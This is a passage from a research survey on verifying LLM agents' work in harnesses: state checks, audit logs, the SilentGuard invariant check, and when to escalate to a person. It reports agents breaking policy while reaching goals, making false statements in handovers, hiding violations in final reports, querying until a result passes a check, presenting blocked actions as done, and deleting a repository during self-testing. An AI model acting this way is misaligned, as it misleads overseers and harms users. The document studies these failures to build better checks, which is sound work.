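| The agent assigns D | 4 | A, B, C, D |
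| A workflow lowers the clearance of a user with more than three items | 3 | A, B, C, D |
| A second workflow removes every item above the user's clearance | 3 | A, B |

The agent sees only that the first call succeeded, so it assigns E as well, which now breaks the clearance rule. A check that E belongs to the user would pass. A check at the end for both D and E would find D missing, but it would not reveal the broken rule or that the user has lost C, which nobody mentioned.

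Gupta and colleagues built 50 tasks like this from ten templates, each designed to lead the agent into breaking a rule. The tasks take 13 actions on average. A program tested whether the agent reached the goal and whether it broke any of the rules. Every model worked under two conditions. In one it saw only the tools' responses, and in the other it also saw an audit log listing the changed fields with their old and new values. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

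| Model | Goal reached, responses only | Of these, rule broken | Goal reached, with audit log | Of these, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 16 | 21 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 14 | 29 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 18 | 11 |

When the four models saw only responses, they reached the goal 59 times but broke a rule in 49 of those runs. A check limited to the goal would have passed all 59. Showing the models an audit log of the changes raised the number of successes without a broken rule from 10 to 37, and raised GPT-5.1's rate of such successes from 2% to 14% of tasks. But the models still broke a rule in 47 runs that reached the goal, so the rules need a separate check even when the agent can see the changes.

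Models also struggled to use the log when their only task was to find the violation. Given a finished run, GPT-5.1 identified both the broken rule and the action that broke it in 4% of cases from the responses and 42% with the log. Runs that broke several rules were the hardest, and their records averaged 109,000 tokens, about twice the length of records with a single violation.

A program can test many of these rules with much less work. For example, one query can look for anyone who holds equipment above their clearance. But someone first has to know that the rule matters for the task. Flagging every unexpected change instead would be noisy, since the sample log in the paper lists 88 changes in four tables. Audit logs also cost money to keep and often require special access.

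The results show that such damage can happen without any sign of it in the tools' responses. They are not a basis for estimating how often it happens in companies, because these tasks are deliberate traps and 2% of 50 tasks is a single task.

### The right end state by the wrong route

A corrupt success is a run that ends in the required state but breaks the required procedure. *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing agents against company policy, gives the example of an agent that books a flight before the customer has confirmed the itinerary and price. If the customer then agrees, the final database is the same as if the agent had asked first.

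Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common this is on tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark that Advani used. Three agents attempted each airline and retail task four times. The benchmark's own verdict, U, depends mainly on the final database. Cao and colleagues multiplied it by six further conditions, each equal to 1 or 0:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

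The first four require that the agent followed the policy (pc), described it correctly (pf), did what it claimed to have done (ec) and reported data accurately (df). The last two require that it respected the user's stated wishes and answered their questions (qf).

| Agent | Domain | Original success | Success with all six conditions | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
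| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The range of 27% to 78% includes cases of false statements as well as broken procedures. In the airline runs, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 65% for Kimi and 55% for Mistral. A harness that checked only the order and content of tool calls would therefore miss many of these cases.

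Some of the false statements would do harm, including in a handover to a person. In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in the summary when it transferred the customer to a human. The employee receiving it would have had little reason to doubt it. The run counted as a success because the task required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged.

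Other violations concerned consent. In two Kimi runs, the customer chose to receive a refund on a certificate. The system rejected the certificate, so the agent used the customer's gift card instead, without asking. The gift card happened to be the benchmark's expected refund method, so both runs passed.

All six conditions depend on a model judge, GPT-5, which read the policy, the correct solution and the whole transcript, and noted where each violation occurred. For two kinds of error, Cao and colleagues used a program to compare the agent's calls with the expected ones, and this confirmed about 90% of GPT-5's findings. People confirmed 89% of a sample of 150 other findings. The team also examined all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and judged 94% to 95% of them to be real, depending on the agent.

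These reviews show that the judge was usually right when it reported a violation, but not how many violations it overlooked. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents being judged, and it came out best. If it was lenient with its own transcripts, the 27% figure is too low, and a review of reported violations would not reveal that. There were also errors in the other direction. In 4 of the 14 airline cases in which Mistral apparently failed to carry out an action, the agent was not at fault because the simulated customer had ended the conversation.

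The count also gives every violation the same weight. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found 449 instances on tau2-bench of an agent writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. This usually doesn't affect the customer, whereas charging the wrong card does. A harness that escalated every violation would send people many trivial ones.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports much better results for rules that a program can test. It includes 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, such as actions the agent must not take or records it must not change. Agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 runs. This figure covers both failed and successful runs and excludes most false statements, so it doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, but it suggests that their high figures depend a good deal on their broad definition of a violation.

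Agents that break a rule have often already read it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in a harness that told them to keep working whenever they stopped before the task was complete. Almost all the violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output, and in most of the runs examined the agent had written the rule down. The agent's final report often did not mention the violation. The added pressure to finish increased the number of violations. A loop that sends an agent back to work until a state check passes applies similar pressure, so it needs a separate check on whether the agent followed the rules.

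The tool log is the natural place to look for broken procedures. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores a run as J = T ∧ S, where T means that the agent completed the task and S means that the recorded actions stayed within the restrictions. In one task, the agent has to create a folder with certain access permissions. If it also opens a file that is off limits, it fails, even if the permissions are correct. For a flight booking, a program can likewise verify that the customer sent a message before the booking call, but determining whether the customer agreed to this flight at this price requires reading the message.

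### The user's wish and the later effect

Sometimes the agreed terms exist only in the conversation. In one of the runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer asked Mistral to upgrade a ticket to economy class. The agent misstated the original price as $131 when it was $161, and quoted a difference of $69 without looking up the new fare. The customer agreed to pay $69 by gift card. The upgrade then cost $209. The run passed, because the cabin, the passenger and the payment method were all as the task required. For the upgrade alone, the relevant part of the check amounts to:

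[cabin = economy] ∧ [payment method = the gift card]

The check is missing the condition [amount charged ≤ amount agreed], which would be false here because $209 is more than $69. To apply it, the harness would have to take the agreed amount from the customer's message and the real price from the airline. It should compare them before the charge, because only the customer can decide whether to buy the upgrade for $209.

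A wish may also never come up in the conversation. Suppose a user asks an agent to book Room 4 for Tuesday at ten, without telling it that the meeting is an interview with a candidate who uses a wheelchair. The agent books the room correctly, but the room is up a flight of stairs, which the user doesn't know. No postcondition taken from the request would catch the problem, but a confirmation that mentions the stairs would give the user a chance to notice it.

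In other cases the result is right when the harness reads it, but the action itself later makes it wrong. In the ServiceNow example, a read immediately after the first assignment could show that the user had D, because the workflows had not yet removed it. Gupta and colleagues observed that workflows could undo a completed task while the agent still treated it as done.

A result can pass the check and be undone hours later. Suppose an agent books a room at 9:00, and the harness finds the booking five seconds later. At 18:00, the booking system deletes it because the user already had two bookings that week, the most anyone is allowed. The first read was up to date, and nobody else interfered. Waiting another minute would not have helped. The harness needs a second read after 18:00, but by then the agent has finished and the user has stopped watching. That read therefore has to be scheduled,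 with a named person to notify.

An agent may also pass a check without doing the work the check was meant to confirm. A pass is therefore better evidence when the agent could not influence the check or the data it uses.

### Silent failures in one production system

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from benchmarks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) instead describes failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and alerts through messaging apps. By June 2026 the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 declared checks on its code, settings and running services. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed the system as healthy. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

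A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the incidents, for example because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. In one incident, a character-encoding error filled a store of notes with error messages, and a language model turned them into a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. A check that the digest existed and had gone out on time would have passed.

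Some of the checks were broken. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk failed because macOS did not let scheduled jobs access it. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal when it should have recorded it as unknown. In another incident, the harness looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field. For months, it found no code, ran an empty program each time and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking what a new check was supposed to protect and seeing the check still pass. Every new check now has to report a failure in such a test before Wu relies on it.

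Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the declared checks could have done:

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the existing checks have prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Did they give a partial early warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Would the checks added afterwards block at least half of a recurrence? | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Did the failure concern something no check had ever covered? | 12 of 15 |

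This is one author's account of one system over a short period. Claude helped to build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody independent classified the incidents. The selection of incidents matters even more, because a failure entered the record only if the automated indicators had missed it. The record therefore omits failures that a check caught at once, and it can't be used to count how many failures the checks prevented. Wu points out this selection effect for the unit tests, which discovered almost none of the recorded failures, but it also makes zero out of 15 almost inevitable and raises the share of failures that people noticed.

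The 87% is Wu's judgement of what the new checks would do, not a count of repeats they stopped. The 12 of 15 figure is more informative because it concerns why the misses happened. Most happened because nobody had thought of that kind of failure, so running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped.

### Adding a check after each failure

A defender of state checks can reply that they don't have to anticipate everything. Each failure can lead to a new check, just as programmers add a test after fixing a bug, so coverage will grow over the years. Wu reports some evidence for this. Two days after a missing line of code was repaired in one script, the same line was found to be missing from eight others, because an automated tool had edited them all in the same way. But when Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of all the code, the same failure did not recur during the study.

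Adding a new check helps most when failures repeat, and many do. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 107 of the 170 confirmed failures came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness. One new check for such a weakness would catch it in all of those frameworks. However, the frameworks shared a model and similar prompts, so failures across different models may have less in common.

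The reply is much weaker for new kinds of failure. Wu counted at least 28 silent failures within the 22 incidents, and they kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the checks accumulated, each time in a new form. A repair caused one of them when its new function for retrying failed steps stopped twenty scripts partway through. Even known rules are hard to cover in advance. In *PROBE*, a set of scripted test conversations covered 5% of a policy, and 55% when given what triggers each rule.

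Someone also has to notice a failure before it can lead to a new check. In Wu's system, the owner spent half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would. A check added after the first wrong payment or deleted archive protects only later customers.

An agent that asks a person for help only after a failed check will never ask about a wrong result that passes. One remedy is to have someone review a random sample of passed results, which also gives an estimate of how many are wrong. The sample has to be fairly large. If a person reviews 100 passed results and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% of all passed results could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

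## Who acts on a failed check, the agent or the software around it

When a check fails, the harness can pass the result to the agent with a warning and let the agent decide what to do. It can also explicitly allow the agent to answer that the result is unknown. Or it can take the decision away by withholding the result, blocking the next action or ending the run. The choice matters for escalation because an agent that disregards a warning will not ask a human about it.

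The system in *POLAR* (2026) screens agents' tool calls and can block a risky call, ask for consent, or log the call and continue. Its comparison of these policies would be the most direct evidence on asking versus blocking, but *POLAR* withholds the results because the surviving records are incomplete and contradictory. The best available evidence comes from a study with no option to ask a human.

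### Wrong answers with a success code

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies agents that look up numbers through APIs. An API can ignore part of a request and still return a success code and a plausible number, which the paper calls a silent API failure. The agents only read data, so the check tests the answer to a query, not the effect of an action. But a failed check still raises the question of whether the agent or the harness (the software around it) should act.

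To see how common such failures are, Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research APIs. They sent each one a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered query. Some of the errors were enormous:

| API | Count with the misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
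|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

The other five APIs rejected the unknown name with an error, which an agent can see and correct. Three APIs silently ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that could be tested silently returned fewer records than requested. In total, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The survey did not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

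### The count identity

Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard that looks for such failures with invariants, which are relations that must hold among results whatever the right answer is. Suppose an agent asks how many records meet several conditions. Pick one of the conditions, C, and call the rest F. Every record that meets F either meets C or doesn't, so the two groups must add up to the total:

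N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F)

N is the count that the API returns. The agent has already asked for the first count, and the harness sends the other two queries itself.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a catalogue of 400 tissue samples. Of its 120 tumour samples, 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. The agent asks how many tumour samples passed, but the API ignores any condition on quality control:

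| Query | Working API | API that ignores quality control |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and passed | 90 | 120 |
| Tumour and not passed | 30 | 120 |
| Tumour | 120 | 120 |
| Sum of the first two | 120, as required | 240, so the check fails |

The harness has to test every condition, because a test of one can miss a fault in another. Suppose 250 of the 400 samples passed quality control, and the API instead ignores the tumour condition and returns 250 to the agent. Testing the quality control condition misses the fault, because the API returns 250 samples that passed and 150 that did not, which add up to the total of 400 it also returns. Testing the tumour condition reveals the fault, because the API returns 250 tumour samples that passed and 250 other samples that passed, but a total of only 250. Each condition takes two extra queries, so a question with three conditions takes six.

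If the answer is a list, SilentGuard also checks that every record meets the filter, no record appears twice, and the length matches the reported total. If the API publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses an unpublished parameter name.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

In the main experiment, seven open-weight models had to count the records in a catalogue of 400 that met certain conditions. Each of the 36 tasks had two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only counts, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. Dip and colleagues introduced six kinds of fault, such as dropping the last condition or joining the conditions with OR instead of AND. Each fault recurred on every call, so repeating a query gave the same wrong number.

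| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warn it and permit "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did almost nothing to stop the agents from giving wrong answers, although they had clearly registered it. In tests with an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Dip and colleagues conclude that models give a number unless they have permission not to. Permission helped a lot on average, but one model still gave wrong answers in 59% of runs.

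When the harness ran no check to provide evidence of bad data, 73.3% of answers were still wrong, even though the prompt said that APIs can return wrong data and allowed the agent to say that it could not determine the count.

To separate evidence from enforcement, the team had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge each result. The judge either saw the results of the harness's extra queries or did not, and the harness either passed its verdict to the agent as advice or blocked the counts it flagged. These are the shares of wrong answers:

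| | Verdict as advice | Flagged counts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking had almost no effect when the judge lacked the extra queries, because a wrong count looks like a right one. With the queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Only the queries and blocking together worked. SilentGuard does better by comparing the counts directly, without a judge that can misread them. The judge also flagged 13.9% of the fault-free runs.

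SilentGuard enforces a failed count check in stages:

1. It repeats the request once, and releases the new result if that passes.
2. If the check fails again, it removes the count from the response and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
3. If the agent then reports a count that has not passed the check, it rejects the answer.
4. After two rejections, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

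Removing the failed count mattered. A variant that left it visible but still accepted only checked counts produced 8.8% wrong answers, and up to 24.8% for one model. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept sending queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count as the answer to the original question. Requiring a verified result can therefore lead an agent to look for any result that passes the check, even if it doesn't correctly answer the question.

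### Whether stronger models heed the warning

Dip and colleagues later added three versions of GPT-5.6. Without a check, they gave wrong answers in 70.2% of the faulty runs on average, and with SilentGuard in 0.5%. Their reactions to a warning varied widely:

| Wrong answers under faults | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
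| Warning with permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholding | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol's results give some support to the idea that a good enough model will act on evidence by itself. But the warning system also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, and the paper does not explain why. Accuracy on those tasks was 98.1% with SilentGuard.

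When the models had to run the identity check themselves, they gave few wrong answers (4.5%) but answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, apparently because they mostly declined to give a count. An agent that runs its own check can therefore stop far too often as well as too rarely. All three models come from one vendor, and company policy prevents it from releasing the logs, so outsiders cannot investigate why the models behaved so differently.

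Other research finds that agents defer to tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models that could answer 85% to 94% of the questions without help adopted a corrupted tool result on about half of the questions they had answered correctly on their own. This makes it less surprising that agents often accept a number despite a warning next to it.

### When the check itself may be wrong

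Withholding a result is reasonable only if the check is reliable. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for harnesses that treat strong and weak signals differently, and SilentGuard has a simple rule for this. Software learned some of its checks, such as "the price is always positive", from earlier responses, much as Daikon infers conditions from past runs. If a learned check held on all n clean examples, SilentGuard estimates the probability of a false alarm as

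α = 1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates α, the chance that a check will fail on the next clean example, as 1/(n + 2) if the check has held on all n clean examples so far. The estimate is 10% after 8 examples and 2% after 48. The harness withholds a result only if α is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 clean examples. Otherwise it leaves the result visible and warns the agent.

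The estimate assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, so it doesn't guard against coincidences, such as the recorded invoices all being below €5,000. The experiments also barely tested the threshold. On ToolMaze, the benchmark where SilentGuard used learned checks, no check had more than 52 clean examples, so the harness always warned. In a separate trial there, tasks succeeded slightly less often with withholding on learned checks (32.1%) than with warning (33.5%).

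SilentGuard treats the count identity as exact and sets its false-alarm rate to zero, but this too assumes that every record is counted as either meeting a condition or not meeting it. Suppose that 90 of the 120 tumour samples passed, 20 failed and 10 were never tested. A database may leave the untested samples out of both groups. The counts would then add up to 110, and the harness would withhold a correct answer of 90. The identity can also fail if totals change between queries. It held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

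One of the six faults in the main experiment produces false alarms of this kind. The API answers the agent's question correctly but ignores the word "not" in the harness's queries, so the identity fails. Without a check, agents gave wrong answers in only 6.2% of these runs, compared with 77% to 93% for the other faults. With SilentGuard, the share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and this fault probably accounts for most of the correct answers that were suppressed.

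### What withholding leaves unsolved

The low share of correct answers shows that SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by abstaining. It also misses any fault that preserves the identity. For example, an agent may ask for the records in `batch_1` from an API that matches every batch whose name starts with `batch_1`, including `batch_10`. If `batch_1` has 40 records and `batch_10` has 60, the API returns 100 records instead of 40. The check still passes because the API reports 300 records outside the batch and 400 in total, and 100 + 300 = 400.

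Dip and colleagues tested the harness on six new types of fault, which they wrote after finalizing the method and ran without a model. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. For two of the six types, the check never flagged the fault. An alternative that tried to recalculate the count by another route gave more correct answers, but it also marked 49 wrong counts as verified, which is arguably worse than a plain wrong answer because the person has been told the count is safe.

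Most of the evidence comes from counting tasks. In a smaller test, agents listed the matching records, and wrong lists fell from 49.3% to 9.1% on the faults used in designing the checks. The results suggest that the harness should also enforce a failed check on a booking, but the study did not test exact checks on writes, such as reading a booking back.

In some cases, the agent could recover after the harness stopped it. In a test on nine real APIs, agents worked from documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from its check on parameter names, which did as well alone. This check rejected the bad request and returned the list of valid names, so the agent could often pick the right one.

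The result was different when the documentation gave the right name but the wrong date format. The harness could detect that the filter had no effect, but it couldn't give the agent the reason. Wrong answers fell from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. Someone who knows the API may recognise the date problem at once, but the experiments didn't include a person. A run ended with "cannot be determined", and treating that as the moment to ask a person for help is an inference from the study.

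### The case for leaving the decision to the agent

One good reason to let the agent decide is that it has the whole conversation in context, which may show that a suspect result doesn't affect the task or that another tool can provide the same information. Another is that the harness can only apply its rules, and it will stop work unnecessarily if they are too strict. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) found that nonbinding warnings raised task completion under injected faults from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain depended on the warning listing other tools the agent could try.

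Agents also use criticism well when they can fix the problem themselves. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of coding agents. In the most successful group, a separate model inspected the finished work, ran its own tests and returned its findings to the agent for repair. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, this raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13% to 25% more than no check. Designs that rejected the agent's claim to be finished and sent it back to check its own work gained 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost 60% to 76% more. Stricter enforcement by the harness therefore doesn't necessarily improve results, which also depend a good deal on whether the agent or a separate model supplies the evidence.

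An agent can do damage when it tries to verify its own work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that was instructed to test its work and deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the part that deployed the code, and the agent failed a task that it had passed without the instructions. A harness that runs a read-only check avoids this risk.

Pointless stops are a real risk when the harness acts on weak evidence. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a model decide whether to accept a finished customer service task after reading at most the last eight messages, with no access to the database. In the retail domain, the model rejected 83 of 137 incorrect runs (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a small airline test, it rejected 7 of 17 correct runs (41%). The check also came too late to prevent harm, because any refund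 or cancellation had already happened.

A harness can also have good evidence about the wrong question. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a project plan whose steps the user could request, cancel or repeat. A program kept track of which steps were done, and marked a step as done only when a valid receipt showed that it had been carried out. An episode succeeded if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once and did nothing else. With ten steps, Qwen3-235B had these success rates:

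| How the record reached the agent | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction for the current step | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction, and the harness refuses violations | 98% | 95% |

Here too, giving the model accurate information worked much less well than enforcement when the model answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the gap between instructing and enforcing was no longer statistically significant, which supports the view that better models need less enforcement. But the advantage of enforcement depends on an accurate record: when the researchers introduced about two errors into the record per episode, success without reasoning fell from 98% to 41%.

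Enforcement lowered performance on another benchmark, PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from ordinary text that it is time to do something it was asked to do earlier. With a smaller model, a harness that enforced its own judgement of when to act blocked about 22 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were right. The agent scored 55%, compared with 63% when it had only the conversation. No exact rule determines whether a remark is the cue to act on an earlier request, so the harness had no better basis for the decision than the agent.

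These results support the argument from context when a check requires interpretation, but not when it is exact. Knowing the purpose of a count doesn't help an agent if the count is provably wrong, and in the main experiment SilentGuard reduced wrong answers without lowering accuracy on fault-free tasks. It makes sense for the harness to decide whether the agent may use a result that failed an exact check, and for the agent to decide what to try next. If the check was learned from few examples or is a model's opinion, the harness should warn the agent and let it say that it doesn't know.

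Blocking an action can work well when combined with a warning, since the agent still chooses how to proceed. In *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow procedures, the harness blocked forbidden calls and explained why. The rate at which agents repeated a blocked call varied by type of rule, but was at most about 4%. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a harness that refused changes forbidden by airline policy raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Both systems block the change before it happens.

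Such protection takes extra tool calls, tokens and time. Most models in *AgentLTL* needed extra tool calls after a block, about six for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for one version of Gemma. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that checking proposed actions against policy before they ran multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. SilentGuard needs no additional model to judge results, but its agents made 3.8 tool calls per faulty run instead of 2.0, and the runs took about twice as long.

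The person also has to be able to see that an action was blocked. In the project experiment, the smaller model's replies presented 70 of 86 refused actions as completed work, because the refusal reached the agent only on the next turn. When the harness reported the refusal in the same turn, the replies presented none of 89 refused actions that way. But Zhang, Kweon and Han note that the refusals in their work have no escalation path, so a mistaken one could leave the user stuck.

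Relying on the agent to report a failed check is risky. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested how agents respond to notices from a system they are trying to access. Four models withdrew in 82.5% of trials when the notice denied them access. They never withdrew when it only warned them or asked them to slow down. That may have been correct, but in practice they also never told the operator about the notice. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, if a failed check requires a person's decision, the harness should send the question itself.

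## When to ask a person, and what to tell them

A failed check shows that the state is wrong, but usually not why. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change the delivery address of an order. The agent sends the change and the tool reports success, but the harness still finds the old address. The database may be slow to show the change, in which case waiting is enough. The warehouse may have locked the order after packing the parcel, in which case the agent needs help from someone there. Or the customer's partner may have changed the address back, in which case only the couple can settle which address is right.

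### Cheaper steps before a question

Several steps can narrow down the cause or repair the damage without involving anyone. They differ in cost and in the harm they can do:

| Next step | Cost | Can it make things worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state again | A query, and perhaps a short wait | No |
| Consult another source | A query to another system | No, as long as it only reads |
| Retry | One more action | Yes, if the first attempt worked or still might |
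| Undo | One more action, with its own check | Yes, if it removes somebody else's change or works only in part |
| Ask a person | Somebody's attention, and minutes or hours of waiting | Only if a deadline passes in the meantime |

The agent should read the current state first, because reading is quick and harmless. Asking a person usually takes more time and effort than retrying, but it leaves the order unchanged. The agent should therefore ask before any retry or undo that could do lasting harm, such as repeating a payment after a timeout without an idempotency key.

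Some harnesses try recovery steps in a fixed order. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes three levels (a retry, a local repair and a new plan) and forbids skipping any of them. This keeps an agent from discarding a good plan over a brief outage, but the retry comes first even when it is the most dangerous step. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robots, has a different sequence for each kind of failure. A robot that can't find its target looks again and then adjusts its view, whereas an unsafe action leads to a safe stop and then a handover to a person. Every attempt uses part of a budget, and when that runs out, the harness has to escalate or end the task. It also records the evidence and earlier attempts, so it can refuse to repeat a failed action without new evidence.

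Some evidence supports matching the recovery step to the failure. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, injected faults into 100 tasks. Their system retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments, and fetches fresh data when its data is out of date. With only one recovery attempt allowed, it reached 94.0% task success, compared with 88.2% for always making a new plan and 85.3% for simply retrying. The faults were simulated, and the system works from a predefined list of failure types, so an unlisted failure would be harder to match with the right step.

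The cheapest step is not always the cheapest way to a correct result. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, interrupted an agent with one temporary tool error late in each of 30 tasks and measured the energy it used:

| Recovery | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start over | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
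| Go back to the start of the interrupted turn | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |
| Continue, with the tools' actual state added to the error notice | 26 of 30 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Continue with an error notice | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |

Continuing used the least energy per run, but going back one turn used the least energy per correct run because it failed less often. After errors early in a task, starting over used 22% less energy per correct run than continuing, since there was little work to repeat. With only 30 runs for each method, the differences in success could easily be chance. Starting over also required resetting the tools, which is possible in a test environment but not after an agent has sent an email.

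A less obvious risk of switching to another tool is that the new route may skip a protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file and verify an authorization before uploading the file. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner, or it may upload the file without scanning it. A postcondition that the file has arrived would pass either way. If every remaining route skips a protection, the agent should ask a person, because it shouldn't waive a security requirement on its own.

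### Calculating whether to ask

After these steps, the agent may suspect a cause and still be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates whether a robot in this position should act on its diagnosis or ask a person one question first. The robot has one prepared repair for each possible cause, so a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair.

They measure costs in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong one adds 10, because the robot has to undo it and start over, and a question costs 3 for the interruption. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected cost of acting on it is:

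acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

If the robot asks, it pays for the question and then carries out a repair. After an unhelpful reply it falls back on its own diagnosis, so the cost of acting appears inside the cost of asking:

asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal when 11 − 10p = 6 − 1.5p, which gives p = 5 / 8.5, or about 0.588. Asking is the better choice if the robot's diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. Two cases on either side of the threshold show the difference:

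| Diagnosis is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 11 − 4 = 7.0 | 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 | Ask |
| 80% of the time | 11 − 8 = 3.0 | 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 | Act |

The threshold depends heavily on the price of a question. With the other numbers unchanged, a price of c gives a threshold of (8 − c) / 8.5:

| Price of a question | Ask if the diagnosis is right less often than |
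|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

When the penalty for asking is 8 or more, a question isn't worth asking even for a robot whose diagnosis is always wrong. Interrupting a busy person can therefore do more harm than the minor mistake it would prevent.

The formula also shows how much it matters whether a mistake is reversible. Let w be the extra cost of a wrong repair, u the probability of an unhelpful reply and e the probability of a wrong one. Pathak and Krishna's threshold then simplifies to:

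threshold = 1 − (c/w + e) / (1 − u)

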